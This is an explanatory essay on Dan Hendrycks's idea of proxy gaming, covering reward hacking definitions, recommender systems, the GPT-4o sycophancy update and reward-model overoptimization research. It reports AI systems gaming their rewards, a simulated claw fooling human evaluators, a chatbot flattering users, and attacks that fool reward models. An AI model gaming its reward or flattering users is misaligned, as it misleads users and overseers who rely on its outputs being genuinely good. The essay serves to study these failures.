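# Dan Hendrycks on proxy gaming in machine learning safety

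## What does Hendrycks mean by proxy gaming?

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. He uses the term "proxy gaming" for a failure in which an automated system or a person scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal by exploiting differences between the stand-in and the goal.

Hendrycks often uses the example of an AI agent that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a game in which boats race around a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers wanted the boat to race well. Hendrycks calls this the idealized goal, meaning what the designer wants, which is often hard to define or measure. Because a learning system needs a number to increase, the researchers used the game's points as a proxy, a measurable target that takes the place of the goal because the two seem to go together. The optimizer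 is whatever searches for high scores on the proxy. Here it was the training algorithm, which kept adjusting the agent towards behaviour that earned more points. The agent learned to stay in a spot where the boat could hit the same three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. The boat crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it collected more points than it could have by following the course.

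The last term is optimization pressure, the total effort an optimizer has put into raising its score on a proxy. It depends on the incentives, the optimizer's capability and how long it has had. Early in training, the agent's points and its racing improved together, since an agent that cannot steer can neither score nor race. They diverged only under further pressure, so a designer who checked halfway through would have seen a proxy that worked.

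### From alignment to robustness

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field's open problems into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (building systems whose objectives match human values) and external safety (the setting in which people run the systems). Proxy gaming comes under alignment, under the heading "Objective Proxies Can Be Brittle". Apart from the boat, the examples involve people. A governor of Delhi, "as the story goes", offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Students take easier courses to protect their grade averages. Academics put citation counts ahead of research that matters.

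In each of these cases someone is exploiting the system, and that seems to be what Hendrycks and his coauthors had in mind in 2021. They put platforms that maximized clicks and left many users worse off in a separate category, unintended consequences, which covers outcomes that neither the party that set the proxy nor the agent that optimized it intended.

Readers of the 2021 paper could easily miss its connection to existential risk, meaning dangers that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks explained in comments for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment, that the paper was for machine learning researchers at large. He wanted more than a third of them to work on safety, and he thought that talk of artificial general intelligence was a nonstarter for most academics. The paper therefore leaves out that phrase, and contains only hints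 of existential risk or the phrase "permanent catastrophe". It also does not frame every problem as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, because most researchers work on things like text and images and do not use its methods. Hendrycks granted that an existential catastrophe would probably require agents that are competent at making long sequences of decisions, but he thought that researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the simulated worlds used to test such agents. He also stated how each of the paper's problems related to existential risk, and for proxy gaming he wrote only "Obvious."

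It is not that obvious, and Hendrycks gave an argument for it a year later. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list eight speculative hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, including weaponization, deception and power-seeking. The fourth is "proxy misspecification". Goal-directed AI systems need measurable objectives, but it is hard to create general-purpose objectives that capture human values. By default, such systems may therefore pursue simplified versions of those values, and a sufficiently powerful system that pushed a flawed objective to an extreme could bring about a world far from anything people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika's evidence comes from recommender systems. It supports the earlier steps of the argument but gives little support to the last, which concerns much more powerful systems, though they do call the hazard speculative.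 The new name also shifts attention from how the optimizer behaves to which objective the designer chooses, although "proxy gaming" still appears in the same paper as one of the things that anomaly detection might catch.

Hendrycks returned to the older name, proxy gaming, in a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks written with Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They treat it as one route to rogue AI, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests, alongside goal drift, power-seeking and deception. They add the premise that a more intelligent agent will find more loopholes, and that an agent with more power to act in society will have more means of using them. They also now count recommender systems as proxy gaming outright, along with a US healthcare algorithm that is harder to classify than they acknowledge.

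In his textbook on AI safety, ethics and society (first edition dated 2025), Hendrycks moves proxy gaming to the subject of robustness and discusses it next to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model err. This is largely consistent with his earlier work. He and his co-authors had already written in 2021 that a system that encodes a proxy must become more adversarially robust, so the textbook now discusses the problem alongside its proposed remedy.

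The textbook also has a better anecdote than the cobras. In 1902, Hanoi's new sewers had become a breeding ground for rats, and the French colonial administration, worried about plague, paid a bounty for each rat killed. To keep collection simple, it asked only for the tail. Some people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Others raised rats for the bounty. The officials wanted fewer rats, but they paid for dead rats and counted tails. Releasing tailless rats exploited the difference between a tail and a dead rat, and raising rats exploited the difference between dead rats and fewer rats.

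Hendrycks has described the same mechanism since 2021 and still uses the boat example, but how much exploitation he requires has shifted. Without remarking on it, he moves between a narrow sense of proxy gaming, in which something has to find and use an error in the proxy, and a wide sense that includes any system that optimizes a poor proxy with bad results.

### Goodhart's law as a matter of degree

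The principle behind these examples is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know it as the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hendrycks and colleagues printed the slogan without comment in 2021, but in the textbook Hendrycks objects that it makes robustness to optimization pressure sound like something a proxy either has or lacks. He sees robustness as a spectrum. The correlation between a proxy and a goal may weaken a little as pressure rises, or vanish, or change sign. It changed sign in Hanoi, where a tail was at first evidence of one fewer rat, but more tails went with more rats once people were breeding rats for the bounty.

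This correction matters for everything Hendrycks recommends, because if every measure failed as soon as it became a target, building a sturdier one would be pointless. If proxies instead differ in how much optimization pressure they can withstand, a designer can compare them and can also limit the pressure. However, optimization pressure as Hendrycks defines it has no unit. Incentives, capability and time do not obviously add up to a single quantity, so "more robust" has a clear meaning only where an experimenter has chosen a measure of pressure beforehand.

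### Reward hacking and its formal definition

Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the boat's behaviour reward hacking. Reward hacking and proxy gaming overlap almost entirely when the proxy is the reward an agent receives in training. Hendrycks's term is broader because it also covers the rat breeders, the students and sales staff who make pointless calls to meet a quota.

Reward hacking does have something that proxy gaming lacks, which is a mathematical definition. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first one. A policy, in their sense, is a rule that fixes how an agent behaves in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for the true reward. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

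J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward, and unhackable if no such change exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner. Whether an incomplete proxy is hackable therefore depends on how the combined value of the omitted things compares with the value of each thing that remains.

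The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the agent may also randomize, and neither reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies just as the true reward does. The proof starts with a policy that is best by both measures and one that is worst by both. The agent tosses a weighted coin at the start, playing the best policy with probability λ and otherwise the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily, so any other policy π must match one of these mixtures on proxy reward, at λ = α, and one on true reward, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them does better than π on one measure and worse on the other, which unhackability forbids. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rankings are the same. The proof takes more work for agents that cannot commit to a coin toss at the start, but the result still holds.

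Over the full range of policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that agree with the true reward about every comparison and those that are constant and so express no preference. This makes the definition awkward, because if practically every proxy is hackable, a designer learns very little from knowing that a particular one is. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy may still be safe under limited optimization. They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Calling a proxy hackable means only that reward hacking is possible, whereas Hendrycks uses "proxy gaming" for cases where it happens. He also treats robustness as a spectrum, while under this definition a proxy is either hackable or not.

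Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call the earlier definition "clearly too restrictive." In their view, a definition must settle which proxies count as reasonable and how bad the outcome has to be. Training a system on the exact negative of the true reward will lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking, and a proxy that leads to decent but imperfect results has not obviously failed. Their solution, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, uses a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The boat fits this definition very well, since points presumably go with progress among boats that race in the ordinary way,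 and the boat that maximizes points does worse than an ordinary racer. The definition is also much closer than the 2022 one to what Hendrycks describes, because it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward at first.

### Is the healthcare algorithm a case of gaming?

The 2023 overview and the textbook both use an example that tests the narrow and wide readings. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients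 with the same needs.

Hendrycks's textbook is imprecise about some details. It says the algorithm reached 200 million Americans, but that is an industry estimate for all such tools; the one in the study affected millions. It also says Black patients received half the care of equally sick patients, but the researchers measured selection for a programme. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the patients the algorithm selected automatically. The share rose to 46.5 percent in a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The 2023 overview is about right in saying that the number of Black patients selected was less than half of what it should have been.

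But it is unclear what, if anything, is gaming the proxy here. The algorithm was trained to predict costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race, and it did this well. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the median risk score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, which is close to equal. The problem was that cost did not reflect illness equally for both groups. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. That gap existed before anyone trained a model on the data, so even a perfect predictor of cost would have had the same bias. More optimization pressure would not have widened the gap in the way that further training sent the boat in circles.

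Nothing in the study suggests that anyone gamed the spending measure, but a hospital could have done so by ordering unnecessary tests to make its patients look expensive enough to qualify for the programme. Spending would then have stopped tracking illness because somebody was exploiting the link between them, as in Hanoi.

The formal definitions do not establish that the example is proxy gaming either. The cost proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because one can choose a group of patients who cost more and need less, but nearly every proxy is hackable by that definition. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether it is hackable depends on the reference policy, meaning how hospitals would otherwise have chosen patients.

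The healthcare algorithm seems best described as having a bad proxy that nobody gamed, and the 2023 paper is wrong to present it as gaming. The textbook is more careful, perhaps by accident. It includes the case in its pages on proxy gaming, but when Hendrycks defines gaming as the exploitation of errors in a proxy, he refers back only to the Hanoi and boat examples. The case is plainly one of proxy misspecification, a term he has had available since 2022.

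The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An adversarially robust predictor of cost would still have predicted cost, and a monitor for unusual behaviour would not have flagged a system that was working normally. Changing the target helped. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the finding on data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

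## Why not just choose a better proxy? The case of recommender systems

The maker of the healthcare algorithm reduced its bias by changing what it predicted. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks argues that designers often cannot deal with proxy gaming by choosing a better proxy in this way, because some error between a goal and its proxy is often inevitable. He traces the error to three sources: structural errors, limits to supervision and lack of adaptivity.

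A proxy has a structural error when it leaves out something the designer values. In one simulation, the designers wanted to shorten commutes at a motorway junction and told the system to maximize the cars' average speed. The system stopped cars from merging onto the motorway, since the cars already there could then drive faster. Organizations also introduce structural errors when they divide a goal badly. A company that wants long-term profit may ask its sales department to maximize quarterly sales, and the department may in turn judge its staff by how many phone calls they make. Staff then make short calls that produce no leads, and sales fall.

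A designer who cannot write the goal down can ask people to judge results instead, but supervision has limits. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by showing evaluators two clips at a time and asking which came closer to a grasp. The claw learned to move in front of the ball so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Another camera angle would probably have shown that it wasn't, but cameras, evaluators and time are all limited. People also misjudge things they can see clearly, and Hendrycks points out that the preferences people state differ from their idealized ones.

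The last defect is that a proxy may stay the same while the agents optimizing it change. Hendrycks gives the example of a bank that updates its defences after a robbery. Criminals then change their tactics to get around them, so the bank has to keep updating them. Revising a proxy makes it harder to game, but it can lead to what he calls proxy inflation, in which standards keep rising because agents keep getting better at meeting them. Some critics of schools argue that teaching to the test has raised median scores in this way without improving students' education.

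Some of these problems are easier to fix with money than others. A second camera would have helped with the claw, but a platform that wants to promote good videos has no device that measures their quality directly.

### Who is optimizing, and for whose goal?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a platform shows each user, are Hendrycks's main real-world example of proxy gaming. He has used the example in four ways, which differ in both the goal and the optimizer.

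In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that clicks and watch time often leave out wellbeing and work against it. This claim is about measurement and could be true even if nobody exploited these proxies. Later in the same paper, they described platforms that maximized clickthrough rates as a stand-in for enjoyment and "unintentionally addicted many users". Here the company is the optimizer and also chose the proxy. In his 2022 argument about proxy misspecification, Hendrycks added that well-intentioned objectives had led people into conspiracy theories. In that case the optimizer is the algorithm, since presumably nobody at the company picked the videos. In the textbook, the optimizers are YouTube's creators. YouTube recommended videos by watch time, so some creators used misleading titles and thumbnails to attract viewers, and increasingly extreme and hateful material to keep them. YouTube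 eventually gave watch time less weight and added other metrics.

The creators are the clearest case of gaming in the narrow sense, because they found ways to get what YouTube rewarded without making better videos. An algorithm could do something similar if it learned that outrage holds people's attention. But if a company wants revenue and earns more when people watch longer, watch time is a fairly good proxy for its goal. Any loss of wellbeing falls on its users, and a more accurate proxy for revenue would not help them.

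Hendrycks's examples also differ in whose interests the proxy neglects. In the textbook, the neglected values include what advertisers would accept, so YouTube's proxy failed to serve the company's own interests. In the 2021 example, the neglected value was users' wellbeing. Evidence that a platform lost advertisers is therefore not evidence that it harmed its users, or vice versa.

### Do users want what engagement ranking shows them?

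Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted the tweets this kind of ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

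The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more political hostility, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Participants said they wanted to see the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak but passable proxy for what users said they wanted in general, and a bad one for political tweets.

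The obvious alternative is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this, reordering each person's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preference is therefore also a proxy, with a defect much like the one Hendrycks warns of. They got a better result by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which cut hostility without showing people more of their own side. They caution that they had few tweets to choose from, and that engagement ranking had picked about half of them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study in which young American adults designed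 feeds for imaginary users, also recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement.

A larger experiment suggests that a platform can improve on engagement ranking without losing much engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared platforms' default ranking with five alternatives among 9,386 social media users recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the alternatives aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance. Polarization fell significantly, and there were also significant effects on positive experiences on the platform and on active time. The other seven outcomes, including mental health, showed no significant effect.

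That null result matters for Hendrycks's strongest claim about recommenders, that they made users' lives worse. It does not show that engagement ranking is harmless, because none of the five alternatives was built to improve mental health. But Hendrycks's evidence is thin. He cited a study by Kross and colleagues, which found that Facebook use predicts declines in wellbeing among young adults, to show that watch time and click rates trade off against wellbeing. Facebook use involves much more than the ranking algorithm, so the study cannot isolate the effect of maximizing clicks.

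Changing a feed can also have unexpected effects because the recommender keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender treated this behaviour as new information about their tastes, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The campaign's immediate results would not have shown this. This reverses the textbook's adaptivity problem, since the remedy was fixed and the optimizer adapted to it.

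### Do recommenders lead people down rabbit holes?

Hendrycks's claim about conspiracy theories resembles a common claim that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. The worry is reasonable because, according to *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), 70 percent of what people watch there comes through recommendations, and the top one typically plays automatically. Auditors who followed recommendations by fixed rules, with bots or human testers, found ideological bias, but those who tracked real users for months found that the users' consumption of radical videos did not rise on average. Neither method could establish what the same person would have watched without the recommender.

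Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, about three quarters of whom watched far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. The other three followed recommendations by a simple rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar. On average, these three watched less partisan videos than the real person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

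This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing people towards the extremes on average in the early 2020s. It is weaker evidence about the system behind the original story, because YouTube made substantial changes in 2019. The study also measured partisanship, which is different from conspiracy theories. Because bots have no opinions, the experiment could not test whether recommendations change people's views. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the real viewers' tastes, which the experiment would have counted as their own preferences. Still, Hosseinmardi and colleagues wrote that no study had supported the early anecdotal claims of radicalization, and Hendrycks stated his version as fact.

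The mechanism is possible. In controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalized rankings with a reward for engagement polarized audiences and led them to more extreme material.

There is also now evidence that a live feed can change political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* puts the number of participants at 4,965. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm engaged more and moved towards conservative positions. Gauthier and colleagues found that they became 4.7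 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties.

The asymmetry helps explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The algorithm may already have influenced users' politics by then. Milli and colleagues had suggested one way this could happen, in which people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and then see those accounts in their chronological feeds too.

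None of this makes X a clear case of proxy gaming. The experiment compared X's whole algorithm with a chronological feed, so its results don't show whether optimizing for engagement in particular caused the shift. And a change in users' politics is a failure of the proxy only if the platform's goal included avoiding such a change.

### The companies as optimizers

Regulators and courts have focused on the companies. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its parent company's global turnover. In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU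 Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations among the features at issue.

On 6 November the Commission addressed rabbit holes directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Unlike the rabbit hole in the YouTube studies, this one can form through repetition alone, without the videos becoming more extreme. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission's legal complaint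 is that TikTok did not properly assess and reduce the risk. That complaint could be correct even if no one has measured how much harm the feed does.

A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March 2026, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff was a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts at $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The science is disputed. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that such verdicts depend on a view of addiction that experts keep rejecting. A jury's finding about one person is also weak evidence about users in general.

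These cases bear on the word "unintentionally" in the 2021 paper. People at the companies chose infinite scroll and autoplay. If they wanted users to stay longer, and users did, the design worked. Hendrycks and his coauthors may still be right that the harm was unintended, since a jury can hold a company liable for a design without finding that it wanted to harm anyone. But if engagement was the companies' goal, nobody gamed their proxy, and the remedy would have to come from outside the companies, through fines, lawsuits or users who leave.

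### Approval as a proxy: GPT-4o

Chatbot companies can use ratings from their users much as platforms use clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

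The optimizer here was the training process. Users probably did not intend to game anything, and each rating may have been an honest reaction to one answer. The defect is a limit to supervision, because people who enjoy an answer cannot always judge whether it is good for them. OpenAI diagnosed the problem after the fact and had made several changes at once, so it is unknown how much user ratings contributed.

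Even so, the case complicates Hendrycks's advice. The textbook recommends a larger and more detailed set of proxies, and suggests that adding information generally makes gaming easier to prevent. OpenAI added information and apparently got a worse proxy, because the new signal weakened the influence of a better one. Hendrycks does acknowledge that it is very hard to specify how proxies should trade off against one another, and this seems to be where OpenAI went wrong. OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. The small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, none of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

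### When is a proxy better than none?

Despite these defects, Hendrycks calls proxies "useful and often necessary". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works out when maximizing a proxy does harm, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, the world has several features that matter, but the proxy counts only some of them. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy will therefore drive every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because the resources that sustain those features could be used to increase the proxy.

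Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, their sum is what matters, and resources allow any combination for which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The highest possible sum is about 6.64, with x and y both at about 3.32. Maximizing only happiness leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a sum of about 4.25. Whether this does harm depends on the starting values. If x and y were both 3, the sum has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both were 2, the sum has risen from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing even this crude proxy was better than doing nothing.

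Neth derives two conditions from this. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome, although it may still improve on the present. The stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are today. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from the better one. Maximizing a proxy is therefore most dangerous when the features it omits are already at fairly good levels.

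Hendrycks and Neth can both be right, because Neth's results concern the long run. They don't establish how soon the harm begins, and a proxy may do a lot of good first. Twitter's engagement ranking in 2023 might be an example. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets it selected to a feed without it, even though it served them badly on politics.

The model also implies that a designer should measure the true goal if the cost of measuring it is less than the value lost by maximizing the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Nobody has comparable figures for a social media feed. Neth does not think that switching proxies as they fail, or using several at once, solves the whole problem, because a designer who cannot measure some feature will leave it out of every proxy. Neth finds it more plausible to stop optimizing when things get worse, but this requires someone to notice that they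 are getting worse.

Neth's model leaves out strategic interaction, so nothing in it corresponds to YouTube's creators. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, focus on such agents. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy, it creates pressure that makes the proxy worse. They also argue that complexity increases this pressure because it gives agents more ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. This is a reason to doubt that a large platform could list the loopholes in its metrics and close them one by one.

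The amount of gaming depends not only on the number of loopholes but also on how much effort gaming takes compared with honest work. A misleading thumbnail presumably takes a creator much less effort than a better video, so a platform that rewards both equally will probably get many misleading thumbnails. The platform can reduce their number by making them less profitable, even if it never finds every other trick.

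## Can a proxy withstand the system that optimizes it?

Hendrycks's first remedy for proxy gaming applies to proxies that are themselves neural networks, and it is to make them harder to exploit. Chatbot developers, for instance, train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When the chatbot gives an answer that the reward model overrates, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a good one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, therefore calls the policy, here the chatbot, "functionally adversarial" to its proxy. Training finds the network's errors much as an attacker would, even though nobody intends an attack. The proxy therefore needs adversarial robustness, the ability to give correct outputs on inputs chosen to make it err.

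In a forum post about existential risk, Hendrycks gave the strongest form of the argument, that a fully adversarially robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". This is close to true by definition, since it assumes that the model represents human values and that no optimizer can find errors in it. His more useful claim is that under partial robustness, if gaming the proxy becomes difficult enough, the optimizer may do better by pursuing the real objective. But real improvement also gets harder once the easy gains are gone, so a proxy that resists gaming early in training may still fail later.

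### How small errors add up

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses a toy classifier to explain why networks are easy to fool. The classifier takes ten numbers, multiplies each by a weight of 1 or −1, and adds up the results to get a score s. It then converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the textbook's input, the positive products add up to 10 and the negative ones to −13, so the score is −3 and the probability about 5 percent. An attacker may move each number up or down by 0.5. By raising the numbers with positive weights and lowering the others, the attacker adds 0.5 to the score ten times. The score rises to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. (The textbook's table misprints the fifth altered number as 1.5. It should be 2.5, which is the value used in the calculation.)

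In general, an attacker who can move each of n inputs by up to ε can raise the score by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights. With a single input of weight 1, the attacker could have moved the score by only 0.5. Real networks have thousands of inputs or more, so an attacker can change each one very little and still change the result a lot.

The same arithmetic applies to gaming if the score is a reward and the ten numbers are features of an agent's behaviour. The agent gains 5 points by changing each feature slightly, and if the weights are right, this is an improvement. But the reward model might also use 1,000 features that don't matter, mistakenly giving each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. On ordinary behaviour these errors would mostly cancel out, so they would barely affect the model's measured accuracy. Yet an agent that shifted all 1,000 by 0.5 in the favourable direction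 would gain another 5 points. High average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize.

### Measuring over-optimization

Studying this with human judges would be expensive, because they would have to rate answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the language model's answers with the gold model. Hendrycks recommended this set-up because it lets researchers study proxy gaming automatically.

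Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the distribution of answers from where it started, using a standard quantity called KL divergence. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score, relative to its starting value, followed

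R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose that formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

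Hendrycks's definition gives no unit for optimization pressure. KL divergence can serve as one, but only within a single method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

The results support Hendrycks's view that robustness comes in degrees. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so the language model could optimize a larger proxy further and reach a higher peak. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

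One result fits less well with the claim in Hendrycks's textbook that a more intelligent AI will be better at exploiting proxies. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the proxy score and the gold score was nearly the same too. They compared only two sizes, however, and they warn that their formulas may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their models could not do.

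How much more optimization does extra data allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. This fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97 to 99 percent.

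The logarithm comes from choosing the best of many answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers will be about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so even someone who used them perfectly could do no better than pick the best of 2M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so a thousand times as much data raises the possible gain by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. The derivation assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about another's, whereas real reward models generalize. Still, the same formula fitted the trained models, so collecting more ordinary data looks like an inefficient way to make a proxy safe to optimize harder.

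### Training the proxy against attacks

Developers can instead look for answers that fool the reward model and train it on those, which is called adversarial training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find such answers by rewarding it for ones that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Its attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

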